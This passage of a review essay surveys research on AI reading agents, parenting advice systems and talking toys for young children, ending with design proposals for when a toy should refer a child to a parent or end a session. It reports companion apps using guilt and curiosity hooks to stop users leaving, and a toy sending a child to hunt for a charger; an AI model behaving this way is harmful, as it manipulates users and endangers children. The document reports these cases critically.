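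He, Gastón-Panthaki and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed views of StoryPal, an agent designed to read with a child without a parent's help. It uses a language model to write questions for any book and to build on what the child says. The parents of the 23 children who tried it, aged four to seven, valued it for keeping their children reading when they were unavailable, but stressed that it should not replace their own time together. StoryPal also asks about the child's own life, with questions like "Have you ever felt scared like the little bear?" Rosita would ask the whole family a question like that and then stay silent, whereas StoryPal responds to the child itself, so a parent in the next room may never hear the answer.

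Some designs give the parent a record of what the child did with the assistant. In *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025), a chatbot called StoryMate reads with the child, and a dashboard lists what they read and did. A father who sees that his son read about volcanoes could ask him about them at dinner. But he has to open the dashboard and think of a question, which many parents find hard.

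### Giving the parent a part to read

*TaleMate* (Vargas-Diaz, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an e-book for children aged three to six in which parent and child decide who will play each character. They can take parts themselves or give them to any of six artificial voices. The parent presses a button before each line. The app then reads the line aloud if it belongs to an artificial voice, or highlights it and waits if it belongs to a person.

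The story continues only when the parent presses the button, so she can stop after any line to ask why a character is upset. With an ordinary audiobook, she would have to talk over the narrator or find the pause control. TaleMate also lets a child who can't yet read join in by repeating a line after the parent.

According to *An Exploratory Study of Involving Parents in E-book Joint Reading* (2024), the parents in 11 parent-child pairs enjoyed choosing parts and reading together. But reading a character's lines isn't the same as talking with a child. A father could read all of a bear's lines without asking his daughter anything or hearing what she thinks.

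Virginia Tech's *Reimagining Early Learning Through AI-Enhanced Parent-Child Playful Joint Reading* compared TaleMate with and without the artificial voices in 23 parent-child pairs. Early results covered what the children learned about patterns, the subject of the books. Children scored higher in their first round, whether or not it used the voices, but the difference was significant only for those who started without them. The children may have been tired by the second round. The researchers had only begun to analyse how the parents and children talked, so they had no evidence yet that the voices increased conversation.

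### Whether the prompts add any talk

Floppy, a cartoon rabbit in a phone app, provides a better test of prompts alone because it asks questions but can't understand or respond to the answers. In *What color are the fish's scales?* (Lin, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2022), the parent reads an ordinary printed book aloud while the app listens for certain words. When it recognises one, it plays a chime and Floppy asks a question about that page. Children answered Floppy directly after 38 of its 125 questions, but only a person could continue the conversation.

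Twenty parents took part, and the researchers analysed recordings of 18 of them reading *The Rainbow Fish* at home with children aged four to six. Parents led 63% of the 189 conversations during these readings. The share for Rosita was about half that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different definitions. If a parent repeated Floppy's question before the child answered, Lin and colleagues counted the conversation as parent-led, while it would have counted as jointly led in the Rosita study. Parent-led and jointly led exchanges together made up 61.8% of those with Rosita, so parents may have been about equally active with both agents.

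Lin and colleagues report that conversations had an average of 36.3 turns if Floppy started them and 7.72 if the parent or child did. These must be totals for each family, because multiplying them by 18 families gives the 792 turns in the whole study. Dividing by the number of conversations gives a more modest comparison:

| Who started the conversation | Conversations | Turns per family | Turns per conversation |
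| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floppy | 125 | 36.3 | 5.2 |
| Parent or child | 64 | 7.72 | 2.2 |

Conversations were still more than twice as long when Floppy started them, perhaps because of the questions it asked. For example, it asked whether the child could remember sharing something with a friend, which led one child to describe giving away a piece of chocolate. When parents and children started a conversation themselves, they tended to comment on the pictures, as in "See how shiny they are?", which doesn't need much of a reply.

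But longer conversations after a prompt don't show that prompts increase the total amount of conversation. Floppy interrupted at the best points in the book for discussion, where a parent might have asked a good question anyway. Lin and colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledge that they cannot tell what would have happened without Floppy.

*Evaluating the Usability of a Conversational Agent to Enhance Parent-Child Shared Reading* (Leech, Lin and colleagues, 2025) seems to supply the missing comparison. Parents and children talked nearly twice as much when they read with an agent as when they read without it, and they still talked a lot when reading with it about a month later. Parents expanded on the agent's prompts more often than they repeated them.

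This is almost certainly the same project rather than independent support for Floppy. The papers have four researchers in common, both began with 20 parents, and their descriptions of the app and the month-long trial match. The doubling is also hard to interpret because of how the Floppy paper's first session was run. Each pair read one book without the app, the parents watched videos on how to discuss a story with a child, and the pair then read a different book with Floppy. The videos, the new book or the child having warmed up could each have produced some of the extra talk.

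Studies with control groups support the general idea more firmly. *Exploring Chinese middle-class parents' challenges and coping strategies of dialogic reading* cites an American trial of an e-book in which a character called Ramone showed parents how to discuss the story. Among 32 parents and their children, those with Ramone talked significantly more than those in the control groups. *The role of bilingual discussion prompts in shared E-book reading* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of an e-book with a character who asked questions in two languages. It concludes that with help from both the book and their parents, children spoke more English and told stories themselves instead of only listening.

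The 2023 study of Rosita didn't record the same parents reading a plain book to the same children, so it can't show whether Rosita produced a net gain in talk. A mother who usually reads straight through would probably talk more when reading with Rosita, but one who already stops on every page to chat might talk less, because two scripted questions fill the pauses she would have used.

Xu and colleagues suggest a randomised trial comparing an agent that involves parents with one that talks only to the child. This would show whether family questions bring parents into the conversation. The trial would need a third group with a paper book to show whether families are better off with Rosita than with the book.

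Ideally, parents would stop needing prompts like these. One parent in the Floppy study missed the rabbit when reading without it and had started to fill in for it: "I pause it to be my own Floppy." *Parent Teaching Using the Enhanced Moved by Reading to Accelerate Comprehension* (2025) tested an e-book designed to teach Latino parents to ask questions, and four of seven parents asked their children more questions afterwards. The group was very small, but what parents do afterwards is a more useful measure than how much they talk while the software is prompting them.

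### Where the handover fails

Every parent in the 2023 Rosita study sometimes repeated the agent's question word for word, which can help a child who wasn't listening. But a few did little else except press for more detail when the child answered, and they usually got one-word replies. The agent had given these parents a good question, but they also needed a follow-up based on what the child had just said. Xu and colleagues propose that the agent could listen to the family's discussion and suggest follow-ups. This might help a parent who is stuck, but the agent would no longer stay silent and leave the conversation to the family.

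It can also be unclear who should be talking to whom. In the Floppy study, a father repeated part of a question and his son said nothing. When the father told him to answer Floppy, he did so straight away, so he had probably been waiting to answer his father. Parents using Rosita sometimes had trouble switching between helping with the child's question and leading the discussion of the family question. Rosita announces "a family question" on most pages, but a parent who has just been whispering hints may not realise that it is now her turn.

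A prompt also interrupts the story. One parent told Xu and colleagues that her child became distracted because there were "too many family questions". The book has 11 family questions, one per page, and another 11 for the child. Parents who tried StoryBuddy disagreed about when to ask questions. One thought questions on every page broke the flow and wanted them at the end, while another said children would have forgotten the details by then. A parent reading a paper book can change when to ask questions from one evening to the next, and may skip them when the child is nearly asleep.

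The character itself can become the attraction. In the Floppy study, 12 of the 18 parents said their child had grown attached to the rabbit, although it never replied to anything the child said. Several children asked to read with it again, and five parents recommended making it more colourful. This attachment could bring a reluctant child to story time, but the child might come for the rabbit and sit through the parent's reading while waiting for the next chime.

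Language differences can also make it harder for parents to join in. Some children in the Rosita study preferred English while their parents were more comfortable in Spanish. These families usually chose the Spanish book, and the children often answered in English. Xu and colleagues suggest that Rosita could read in the child's preferred language and display the family question in the parent's. A parent who couldn't read an English story aloud could still discuss it with their child.

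All these problems arise when the parent is there. Rosita's family questions and her silence both depend on someone being beside the child, but her design doesn't check whether anyone is. In the five-family pilot, siblings often talked with each other when the parents were absent, and an older one usually led the discussion. A child alone can tell the tablet what his family likes to cook, but he gets no reply and can only tap the screen for the next page.

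## Assistants that advise the parent instead of talking to the child

Unlike Rosita, a parent-facing aid suggests what the parent might say, based on a conversation it hears or one the parent describes. The child gets nothing from it when the parent is out of the room, so it can't easily be used as a babysitter. But it can draw the parent's eyes away from the child, and its advice can be wrong.

Some aids give their advice before the conversation starts. *eaSEL* (2025) describes software that writes conversation starters about feelings, based on videos the child has watched. Five evaluators rated starters for 59 pairings of a video with a social or emotional skill, and found most of the starters relevant. Some evaluators thought that a parent who hadn't seen the video would need more background, such as the characters' names. The company ParentSquare describes a similar feature in *From School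 Updates to Meaningful Conversations at Home*, which adds questions for parents to a school's posts. A mother can read a question and put her phone away before her son comes out of school, whereas advice that arrives while they are talking takes more of her attention.

### COMPASS

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI to the Moment*, describe COMPASS, a research system that advises parents during difficult conversations. To design it, they asked eight parents to record a ten-minute talk with their child about a problem such as a quarrel with a friend. Each parent then went through the recording with the researchers and pointed out where help would have been useful. This produced six functions:

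| Function | What it provides | Change in use from first to second half of session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | An example situation to talk about | −19.6% |
| Suggested lines | Something the parent could say next | Not reported |
| Feedback | Comments on how the parent is handling the talk | +17.0% |
| Summaries | What parent and child have said and felt so far | −10.4% |
| AI as speaker | The AI joins the conversation aloud | +28.9% |
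| Pictures | An image to go with the conversation | +132.5% |

Parents can turn each function on or off with one click, which gives 64 possible combinations. The software transcribes the conversation and updates the first four kinds of advice every 30 seconds. It speaks or draws a picture only when the parent asks.

In the main study, 21 parents, 17 of them mothers, used COMPASS on a touchscreen laptop. Each talked for about 20 minutes with a child aged six to eight about a subject such as criticism from a teacher. The parents switched combinations of functions an average of 7.9 times and together tried 41 of the 64. Suggested lines and summaries were the most popular functions, and the eight most common combinations all included both.

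Mei and colleagues conclude that parents moved from using the AI backstage to treating it as a partner. They base this on parents relying less on scenarios and summaries and more on pictures and the AI's voice. The evidence is thin. The increase in pictures is the only change they report as statistically significant, and pictures were the least used function, so even a large percentage increase may mean only a few more uses. Parents who had known the system for less than an hour may also just have been trying functions they hadn't used yet. In conversations with more turns, parents used the AI's voice less.

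Parents using COMPASS turned off the scenarios and suggested lines when the child was sad or angry. As emotions became more intense, they relied more on summaries and on having the AI speak. They also used its voice more when they wanted to regulate the child, and one parent said that hearing the AI repeat a point "made my opinion more convincing to the child". These are correlations from 21 families, and with 15 contextual factors and six functions, some would look significant by chance. But if the pattern is real, parents hand some of the talking to COMPASS when the child is most upset, so it is no longer purely parent-facing at the time when a parent's own response probably matters most.

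### PACEE

An earlier system from the same group is for parents of younger children. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PACEE*, adapted five steps of "emotion coaching" from the psychologist John Gottman for children aged three to six. Suppose a girl is upset because she didn't come first in a race. With PACEE's help, her father would:

1. help her remember what happened, or describe a similar situation
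2. help her name the feeling and the reason for it
3. show that he understands
4. talk with her about the good and bad feelings involved
5. set limits and look for a solution with her.

The father selects the step he has reached, and the software offers suggestions for it, including lines he can use and pictures of the situation. Afterwards he gets a report on how he handled each step. PACEE also builds a profile of the child's emotional development from an interview with the parent and from the conversation.

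Sixteen parents tried PACEE in a laboratory with their children. Each pair had two conversations, one about not coming first and one about performing on stage. They used PACEE for one and Doubao, a popular Chinese voice chatbot, for the other. The researchers varied the order and gave the Doubao users an on-screen guide to the same five steps. The totals favoured PACEE on every measure, but the conversations with it were also much longer. Dividing the averages by length gives a different picture:

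| Measure | PACEE | Doubao | PACEE, per minute | Doubao, per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in minutes | 14.9 | 9.3 | – | – |
| Conversational turns | 60 | 38 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Parent's words | 1,597 | 994 | 107 | 106 |
| Child's words | 370 | 165 | 25 | 18 |
| Parent's emotion words | 111 | 70 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Child's emotion words | 19 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Families talked for longer with PACEE, but parents talked at the same rate and used emotion words just as often. The study's most encouraging result is that children spoke about 40% more words per minute. One parent said he used to accept a one-word answer, but the advice reminded him "to ask for more details", which might explain the increase. Some of the parents who read with Rosita needed this kind of help.

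The study had no condition without AI. Talking to Doubao may have distracted parents from their children, in which case PACEE would look better than Doubao even if it added nothing to an unaided conversation. Parents found PACEE more satisfying and less frustrating than Doubao, but their sense of competence as parents didn't change significantly. Mei and colleagues say they do not claim that PACEE improves parents' coaching skills, which experts would have to assess.

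### Text messages that prompt parents

Much simpler aids have had larger and longer trials. *One Step at a Time* (York and Loeb, 2014) evaluated READY4K!, a program that texted parents of preschoolers for eight months. The program raised parents' involvement at home and school by 0.15 to 0.29 standard deviations and children's early literacy by about 0.11. *A Text-Based Intervention to Promote Literacy* (He, Ordaz and colleagues, 2021) tested texts sent three times a week for seven months to caregivers of three- and four-year-olds, recruited through two public clinics. The children's literacy rose by 0.21 standard deviations, or about three months' progress, but the texts had no significant effect on the measure of caregivers' involvement. Either that measure missed changes in what caregivers did, or the texts worked in some other way.

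The benefits don't reach every family. A trial of a similar programme in 109 English schools found no significant improvement in reading-related skills, although Covid disruption left only 753 of 3,649 children in the analysis. In *Impact of a Parent Text Messaging Program on Pre-Kindergarteners' Literacy Development*, literacy texts helped children who started the year with stronger skills, while those who started with weaker skills benefited from the comparison texts about health and well-being. Families who most need help with literacy may require easier prompts, or help with something else first.

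Chat2Learn, developed at the University of Chicago, comes closer to prompting conversation. *Talking about Words Boosts Preschool-Age Children's Vocabulary* (Rury, Kalil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 730 low-income American parents to three groups and sent all of them three texts a week for six months. One group received a word, such as "applauding", with its definition and a question asking the child what it meant. A second group received the same definition with a suggestion for using the word in conversation or play, such as asking the child to sing a song and applauding at the end. The control group received messages about nutrition.

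The researchers analysed results for 594 children, whom they tested within two months of the last text. On a 62-word vocabulary test, the definition group scored 3.63 points higher than the control group (0.37 standard deviations), and the conversation group scored 2.30 points higher (0.23). The difference between the two approaches was not statistically significant.

However, the texts had taught 32 of the 62 words on the test. Those words account for 3.13 of the definition group's 3.63 points and 2.01 of the conversation group's 2.30. Neither group gained significantly on the other words. This is still good evidence that a text can get a parent to teach a child something, and the texts didn't make parents more stressed or tired. But the gain was two or three extra words out of 32 after six months. Kalil (2025), in *Key Principles in Developing Generative AI to Boost Parent Engagement*,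 calls the result an eight-month advantage in vocabulary growth, which sounds like a much broader gain.

Rury and colleagues expected the conversation prompts to help more, especially with curiosity, but neither approach reliably affected curiosity. They suggest that the longer prompts may have drawn attention away from the word or required parents to do too much at once. Parents reported that their children enjoyed the conversation prompts more. The researchers didn't record families talking, so the prompts may have led to good conversations that a vocabulary test couldn't detect.

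A laboratory experiment, *Chat2Learn*, did record them. In it, 63 parent-child pairs waited for ten minutes, and a random half of the parents had access to the prompts. Those parents spoke in longer sentences, used a wider range of words and asked more open-ended questions. They also spent less time inattentive or withdrawn, although this result was borderline (p = 0.05). The comparison is realistic because many parents would look at their phones during a wait anyway. The working paper's abstract reports no immediate difference in the children's language, but Kalil's article says it improved too.

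### Adding a chatbot

The published Chat2Learn results come from the version with fixed prompts (Harris School of Public Policy, *Behavioral Insights and Parenting Lab Introduces Mobile App*). The newer version adds a language model. Parents record the child's answers to prompts, and the software uses them to tailor later prompts to the child's interests (Bresciani, 2025, *Boosting the quantity and quality of parent-child language use with Chat2Learn-AI*). If a boy invents an animal that eats clouds, his mother can ask for another question about it, which the fixed-prompt version couldn't provide.

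*Chat2Learn-AI RCT* (Kalil, Koechlin and Michelini, 2026) registers a trial of this version with 1,000 low-income families, due to run from November 2026 to April 2027. Half will receive three to five prompts a week and unlimited access to the chatbot, and the other half will receive no programme. The researchers will measure children's vocabulary in person with a standard test, which should show whether they learn more than the words in the messages. But without a group that receives only fixed prompts, the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the texts. Its listed outcomes also don't include how much parents and children talk.

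Other trials of parenting chatbots have different aims. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of whether a short chat affects parents' plans to vaccinate their children. A parent can get good medical advice from a chatbot without talking to the child any more than before. An older study, *AI-based chatbot micro-intervention for parents*, recruited 170 parents in Argentina to test a 15-minute chatbot lesson on praising children. The lesson covered praising a specific behaviour straight away and not mixing praise with criticism. A parent can take such a lesson after the child is asleep and use it the next day with no device in the room.

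Human coaches set a higher standard for these products. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Field Experiments to Explore Novel Features*, Pernaudet, List and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in the Chicago area in which home visitors helped parents interact with their young children. Parents' speech and children's language improved in both. AI only analysed the recordings, so the results support coaching parents but don't show that a chatbot can do it. But many families can't get a home visitor. *Calling all Parents* describes a programme in Uruguay that offers families on a waiting list for visits a combination of AI, messages and human help by phone. Even a mediocre aid might be better for these families than waiting.

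### What researchers have measured

*Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang et al., 2026) reviews 53 studies of language models in family education, 41 of them from 2025 or 2026. Forty-four were about parents and children, one was about grandparents and grandchildren, and none focused on siblings. Researchers have measured turn-taking, engagement, vocabulary and parents' opinions, but they rarely examine in the same study whether the software works well, changes how the family interacts and helps the child learn more as a result.

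The review also found little evidence about long-term use. Many studies asked parents what rules they would want for an AI system, but few followed families to see which rules they kept. Researchers seldom recorded who noticed bad advice, corrected it or explained the mistake to the child. That work could use up some of the time an aid saves.

Luo and colleagues searched only publications on human-computer interaction, so their review may have missed trials in education or medicine. The laboratory studies record everything the parent and child say, but only for 15 minutes. The text-message trials are large and last for months, but they mostly test the child or survey the parent instead of recording them talking. Neither kind of study shows whether a parent who uses one of these aids for a year talks more with the child.

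Luo and colleagues describe a reading system called CharacterCritique, with which parents and children had fewer exchanges than in ordinary reading but discussed more topics. Judging whether that is an improvement requires looking at what they said, not only counting turns.

### What the advice costs

The most obvious drawback is that the parent has to look at a screen. PACEE produced 513 pieces of live advice for 16 families, or about one every 28 seconds. Mothers speak less to their babies while using a phone, particularly during short checks, and a parent reading a suggestion could miss a child's expression just as the child decides whether to tell them something. The PACEE study can't measure the effect of looking at a screen, because parents had one in front of them in both conditions. Three texts a week require far less attention. In the waiting-room experiment, prompts made parents'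 talk richer even though parents had to stop to read them, so a brief look at a phone can be worthwhile if it starts a conversation.

Advice can also make a conversation stilted. Parents who helped design COMPASS disagreed about how scripted the advice should be. One asked for lines that a parent "could read aloud directly", while another said that the more fixed the format, "the less natural it feels". If a child tells his mother that nobody played with him and she glances at a laptop before saying "That must have been hard," he may notice, and her words could comfort him less even if they are exactly right. The COMPASS parents seemed to sense this when they turned off suggested lines for sad or angry children, and Mei and colleagues recommend that software hold back at such moments.

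A slower risk is that parents stop trusting their own judgement. One PACEE parent thought the AI's evaluation of her child was more rational than her own. Another had assumed that nerves made his son reluctant to go on stage, until the AI suggested that the boy missed his mother's support. The AI may have been right, but nobody established which explanation was correct, and it had only a profile and part of a conversation to go on, whereas the father had known his son for years. Two of the 16 parents doubted the AI's interpretations, pointing out that it might misread subtle feelings or fail to detect when a child was lying.

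Some parents also worried that relying on AI-generated phrases would weaken their ability to find their own, but ten PACEE parents said its suggestions made them more confident. A parent who doesn't know what to say about a lost race may say very little, and a suggested sentence could help her through the first few such conversations until she can manage alone. Both effects are plausible and may apply to different parents. One parent in the COMPASS study kept three functions on throughout because she feared she "would not know how to respond". She might benefit the most from such a system and also find it hardest to stop using.

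The system may also promote values that the family doesn't share. One parent in the PACEE study objected to software setting goals for children, which she considered a parent's job. Another didn't want it to press for answers on subjects that the parents found taboo or the child found sensitive. Kalil suggests that AI could correct parents' misconceptions, for instance by telling them that open-ended conversation builds language better than drilling the sounds of letters. Research on conversation gives her some support. But a grandmother who teaches her grandson his letters every afternoon may be passing on something she values, and a chatbot that calls this a misconception could discourage her from sitting down with him at all.

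Kalil also argues that parents should be able to skip or change suggestions, and parents ask for this control. Parents who used PACEE differed in how difficult they wanted the advice to be, and in when and how often they wanted it. Most of the COMPASS design group wanted the software to propose a set of functions and leave the final choice to them. However, using the controls also takes attention. Mei and colleagues found that parents less familiar with AI tended to stick with one combination of functions, so a system with many settings may mainly suit the parents who need it least. A simpler option is for the parent to choose once, before the conversation, and for the software to stay quiet unless asked.

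### After the advice stops

Kalil hopes that parents who use Chat2Learn will eventually become good enough at these conversations to do without it. Suppose a mother and her son usually have 20 conversational turns over dinner, and 30 on days when a text has given her something to ask. When the texts stop, the number might stay at 30 if she has learned to think of questions herself, return to 20 if the texts worked as a reminder, or fall to 15 if she has got used to waiting for a suggestion.

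Only the last outcome, a fall to 15, would leave the family worse off than before. A return to 20 would be acceptable, since parents can keep using an aid for years, as people do with recipe books, and a few texts a week are cheap enough to continue. But the family would lose the benefit if the company closed or started charging. The risk of falling to 15 is probably greater with live advice than with texts, because a text supplies a subject and leaves the parent to carry on the conversation, while COMPASS and PACEE can supply each sentence.

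None of the trials described here measured how often parents started conversations after the prompts ended. Rury and colleagues tested the children after that point and found that they still knew some of the words. The PACEE study ended the same day.

Developers could also steer a product away from Kalil's goal by the measures they choose. *Chat2Learn* (Bresciani, Kalil and Mayer, 2025) registers a nine-month trial with about 1,000 parents to compare fixed prompts with the AI version. The trial's main outcomes include how many parents opt out and on how many days they message the program. By those measures, the program would do worse if a father cancelled the texts after learning to start conversations on his own, and better if he messaged the chatbot every evening without ever talking to his daughter.

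## How an assistant should behave when a parent could step in

When a child speaks to it, an assistant can answer, answer and suggest involving a parent, refer the child to an adult, or end the session. Its designers must decide in advance when it should do each, without knowing who else will be at home. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe what can happen when designers overlook a situation. One of them watched a five-year-old and a six-year-old play with an AI soft toy. When its battery ran down, the toy told the child to find a charger. The five-year-old began searching the house, and the toy never suggested asking a parent.

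This was one family, and Shah and Murphy-Reuter don't report that the boy came to any harm. But chargers involve cables and sockets, and an adult probably knew where this one was. Saying "My battery is low, so please ask a grown-up to charge me" would have been safer and would have given him a reason to talk to a parent. The toy could also have gone quiet, since it's fine for a game to end when the battery runs out. Shah and Murphy-Reuter want companies to build in cues that send children to a trusted adult at moments like this.

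### A decision table

The best response depends mainly on what the child wants and whether a parent is available. In the table, "busy nearby" means a parent is within earshot but occupied, and "away" means someone else, such as a babysitter, is in charge. E marks cells where researchers have tested something close to the behaviour with children or families, and J marks cells that rest on judgement.

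| What the child wants | Parent free | Parent busy nearby | Parent away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | Answer and add a parent prompt (J) | Answer (J) | Answer (J) |
| A story | Answer and add a parent prompt (E) | Answer (E) | Answer (E) |
| Comfort | Refer to the parent (J) | Refer to the parent (J) | Refer to the adult in charge (J) |
| Permission | Refer to the parent (J) | Refer to the parent (J) | Refer to the adult in charge (J) |
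| Help with a danger | Refer to the parent and sound an alarm (J) | Refer to the parent and sound an alarm (J) | Refer to the adult in charge and alert the parent (J) |
| More, after the agreed ending | End the session (E) | End the session (E) | End the session (J) |

Only five of the 18 cells have direct evidence, all of it from short studies. The evidence for stories comes from the experiments with prompting characters and reading agents, which didn't measure conversation over the rest of the day.

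A child may want several things at once, so the assistant should check them in this order:

1. If there is any sign of danger, refer her to an adult and sound the alarm.
2. If she is upset or wants permission for something, refer her to an adult.
3. If the session has reached its agreed end, or she has said goodbye or wandered off, end it.
4. Otherwise answer her, and add a parent prompt if a parent is free.

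Feelings come before endings so that a child who becomes upset after the last story still gets a reply.

Factual questions are the least serious of the six cases but probably the most frequent in a talkative four-year-old's day. If a girl asks why worms come out in the rain while her mother is sitting beside her, the assistant can answer in a sentence or two and add, "I wonder if you and Mum could find one outside." This gives the girl her answer and the two of them something to do. Refusing to answer and telling her to ask her mother would make the assistant useless, and her mother may not know. A long answer would leave them nothing to talk about.

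It is harder to say what an assistant should do when a child needs comfort. The case for sending the child to a parent is indirect, and rests on research into attachment and into the use of devices to calm children. Children and Screens, which publishes advice for parents, points out that very young children can't yet handle overwhelming feelings alone and need a parent's help to learn how. Nobody has tested whether a sad child goes to her father when an assistant tells her to, or whether he has time for her when she does.

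A child may ask the assistant for permission, but it doesn't know the house rules. If a boy asks whether he can have a biscuit, the assistant may overrule his mother by saying yes or invent a rule she doesn't have by saying no.

Current AI toys don't respond consistently when a child may be in danger. In Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*, testers told the toys that they were hurt, scared or in a potentially dangerous situation. Some replies suggested talking to a parent or another trusted adult, some treated the situation as a game, and some toys refused to engage. Parents can't plan around such varied responses. Even a simple rule that sent every such remark to an adult would be easier to rely on, although it would cause some false alarms during pretend play.

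### Twenty to six

A four-year-old asks her talking bear for a story while her father cooks in the next room. He has told the bear that there is time for one story before dinner. Because he is nearby but busy, the bear should answer, under the table's guidance. It might say, "I know one about a snail who moves house. It's one story, and then it's dinner." This tells her when storytime will end before she gets absorbed in the story.

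Halfway through the story, the child says, "I'm sad." The bear stops and says, "I'm sorry you're sad. Dad's in the kitchen. Go and tell him, and I'll keep our place."

The bear doesn't ask her why, because that would start the conversation her father ought to have with her, and he is the one who can find out that her friend played with someone else today. The reply also gives her a person, a place and something to do, which a four-year-old can follow more easily than advice to "talk about your feelings". The bear keeps her place in the story, so she doesn't miss any of it by going to her father. If the bear has misheard her, as Gabbo misheard the boy who said he was sad, she makes an unnecessary trip to the kitchen.

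A child may go to her father while he is draining pasta, then come back and tell her AI toy bear, "He said in a minute." The bear could say, "Then take me to the kitchen, and we'll finish the snail story near Dad." There, her father can see her face, hear the story, and interrupt it when his hands are free. Once he starts talking to her, the bear should stop and stay quiet.

When the story ends with the snail settled in a flowerpot, the child begs the bear not to stop. It replies, "That's the end of our story. You can tell Dad where the snail lives now." If she pleads again, it stays silent, but if she says she is sad or hurt, it refers her to her father again. It doesn't tell her it will miss her or promise something exciting for tomorrow.

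The drawback of this ending is that her father, who wanted 20 minutes to cook, now has a disappointed child at his knee. Some parents would rather the bear told another story, and they should be able to choose that beforehand or call out "one more" from the stove. If she begs, the bear shouldn't extend the session on its own, since that would teach her that begging works.

### No claims of love, no secrets and a short memory

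In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten American parents about an imagined chatbot that joins in make-believe, and showed them storyboards of two difficult situations. Nine parents worried that their children would become emotionally attached to AI, and eight that it would take over the role of someone important in the child's life. One parent said that a robot as best friend "is what we would want to avoid", because parents want children to share their thoughts with their parents too.

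Based on these interviews, Oh and colleagues propose that an assistant should never claim to be a child's special friend or ask her to keep a secret. They recommend that it send her to a trusted person when she raises school or family problems, health, or distress. These recommendations are inferences, since nobody built the chatbot and the researchers did not interview children.

A toy that isn't allowed to say it loves a child can still be warm. If a child says "I love you", a toy bear can say, "That's a kind thing to say," and go back to the game. It can also express feelings as a character in a story. One parent thought it would be fine for a chatbot to be sad if its character got hurt during an adventure, but not if it seemed depressed and took the child out of the game. By this reasoning, a toy playing a dragon can say it misses its mother but shouldn't say it misses the child.

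The assistant's memory needs a similar limit. Oh and colleagues suggest that an assistant could remember the rules of a game but should not use past conversations to deepen a personal relationship. For example, it could remember that the sofa is a spaceship, so the child doesn't have to explain it again, but it should not open with "You were sad yesterday. I thought about you all night." The law also limits what a company may keep, but this rule would be worth having even if the company stored everything safely, because its purpose is to keep the toy from becoming the one who knows the child best.

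If the bear keeps no record of a child saying she is sad, it can't detect that she has said so every evening for a week. Her parents can notice if they hear about it, so the referral and the summary they get afterwards matter more.

### How a session should end

The best evidence on how to end a session comes from video. Alexis Hiniker, a human-computer interaction researcher, and her colleagues built Coco's Videos, a tablet app in which preschoolers chose a playlist and then planned what to do next. According to the University of Washington, the team presented three versions in 2018. When the playlist finished, one locked the child out, another suggested moving on to a different activity, and the third automatically played more videos.

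Writing for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Hiniker reports that when the playlist ended as planned, children regularly put the tablet away themselves, even though they knew they could watch more. They also often told their parents that they had finished and what they would do next. With auto-play, children kept watching, were less likely to turn the device off, and more often needed a parent to step in. A clear ending can therefore encourage children to talk with their parents, as well as prevent arguments.

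According to Meevee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, a company blog post about the study, locking children out worked no better than reminding them of their plan. If so, it matters most that the device doesn't start something new by itself. The father's limit of one story justifies the bear's refusal. Without such a limit, the bear could remind the girl of her plan and let her decide.

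Young children can keep to plans like these, at least for a short time. *Plan & Play*, by Hiniker and colleagues, describes an earlier app that children used with a parent to plan their time on a tablet. *A systematic review of physical-digital play technology and developmentally relevant child behaviour* (2021) reports that the 11 children in the study, aged four to six, kept to their plans in 93% of planned transitions. Most needed a parent's help to understand the app at first, but 88% could plan a second session alone. Parents and children treated the app as a neutral authority, which may spare parents from always having to say no. However, the sessions took place in a laboratory and lasted only three minutes.

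A talking toy can carry on indefinitely, so its designers have to give it stopping points. Many children will stop by themselves if nothing keeps them going. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children Exploring Picture Books* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called Ollie that tracks where a child is looking in a crowded picture and tells a story about that part of it. In a pilot, ten children aged four to ten could continue for as long as they liked. Most moved to another picture after about three minutes, and their interest often faded after about three pieces of narration. The researchers then made Ollie pause after three pieces and ask whether the child wanted to continue or change pictures.

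Ollie also ends each piece of narration with an open question to make the child curious. This is good teaching in the middle of a picture, but after the last picture it could keep a child from leaving. Apps for adults use the same device on purpose. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps reply to a goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

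In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, and the share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described holding the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes well-being and produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app can let people leave. The paper's abstract gives the 37% as a share of all 1,200 goodbyes, but the share would be 31% with Flourish included.

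De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and say goodbye. When Jessie simply said goodbye back, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more. Curiosity explained the effect of that message, while enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the tactics. Even "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people for 42 seconds. Among those who sent another message after one of these replies, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

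The participants in this experiment were adults, and repeating it with preschoolers would be hard to justify. Children might find it easier to walk away, since they are less bound by manners. But a four-year-old who believes that her toy bear has feelings could take "I need you" literally, and "one more thing" could tempt a child who doesn't want to go to bed. After a goodbye, the assistant should say nothing that invites a reply.

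An assistant should also treat silence as a goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell. If a child drops a talking teddy bear and runs to the door, she has ended the session, and the bear shouldn't call after her.

### What parents hear about it afterwards

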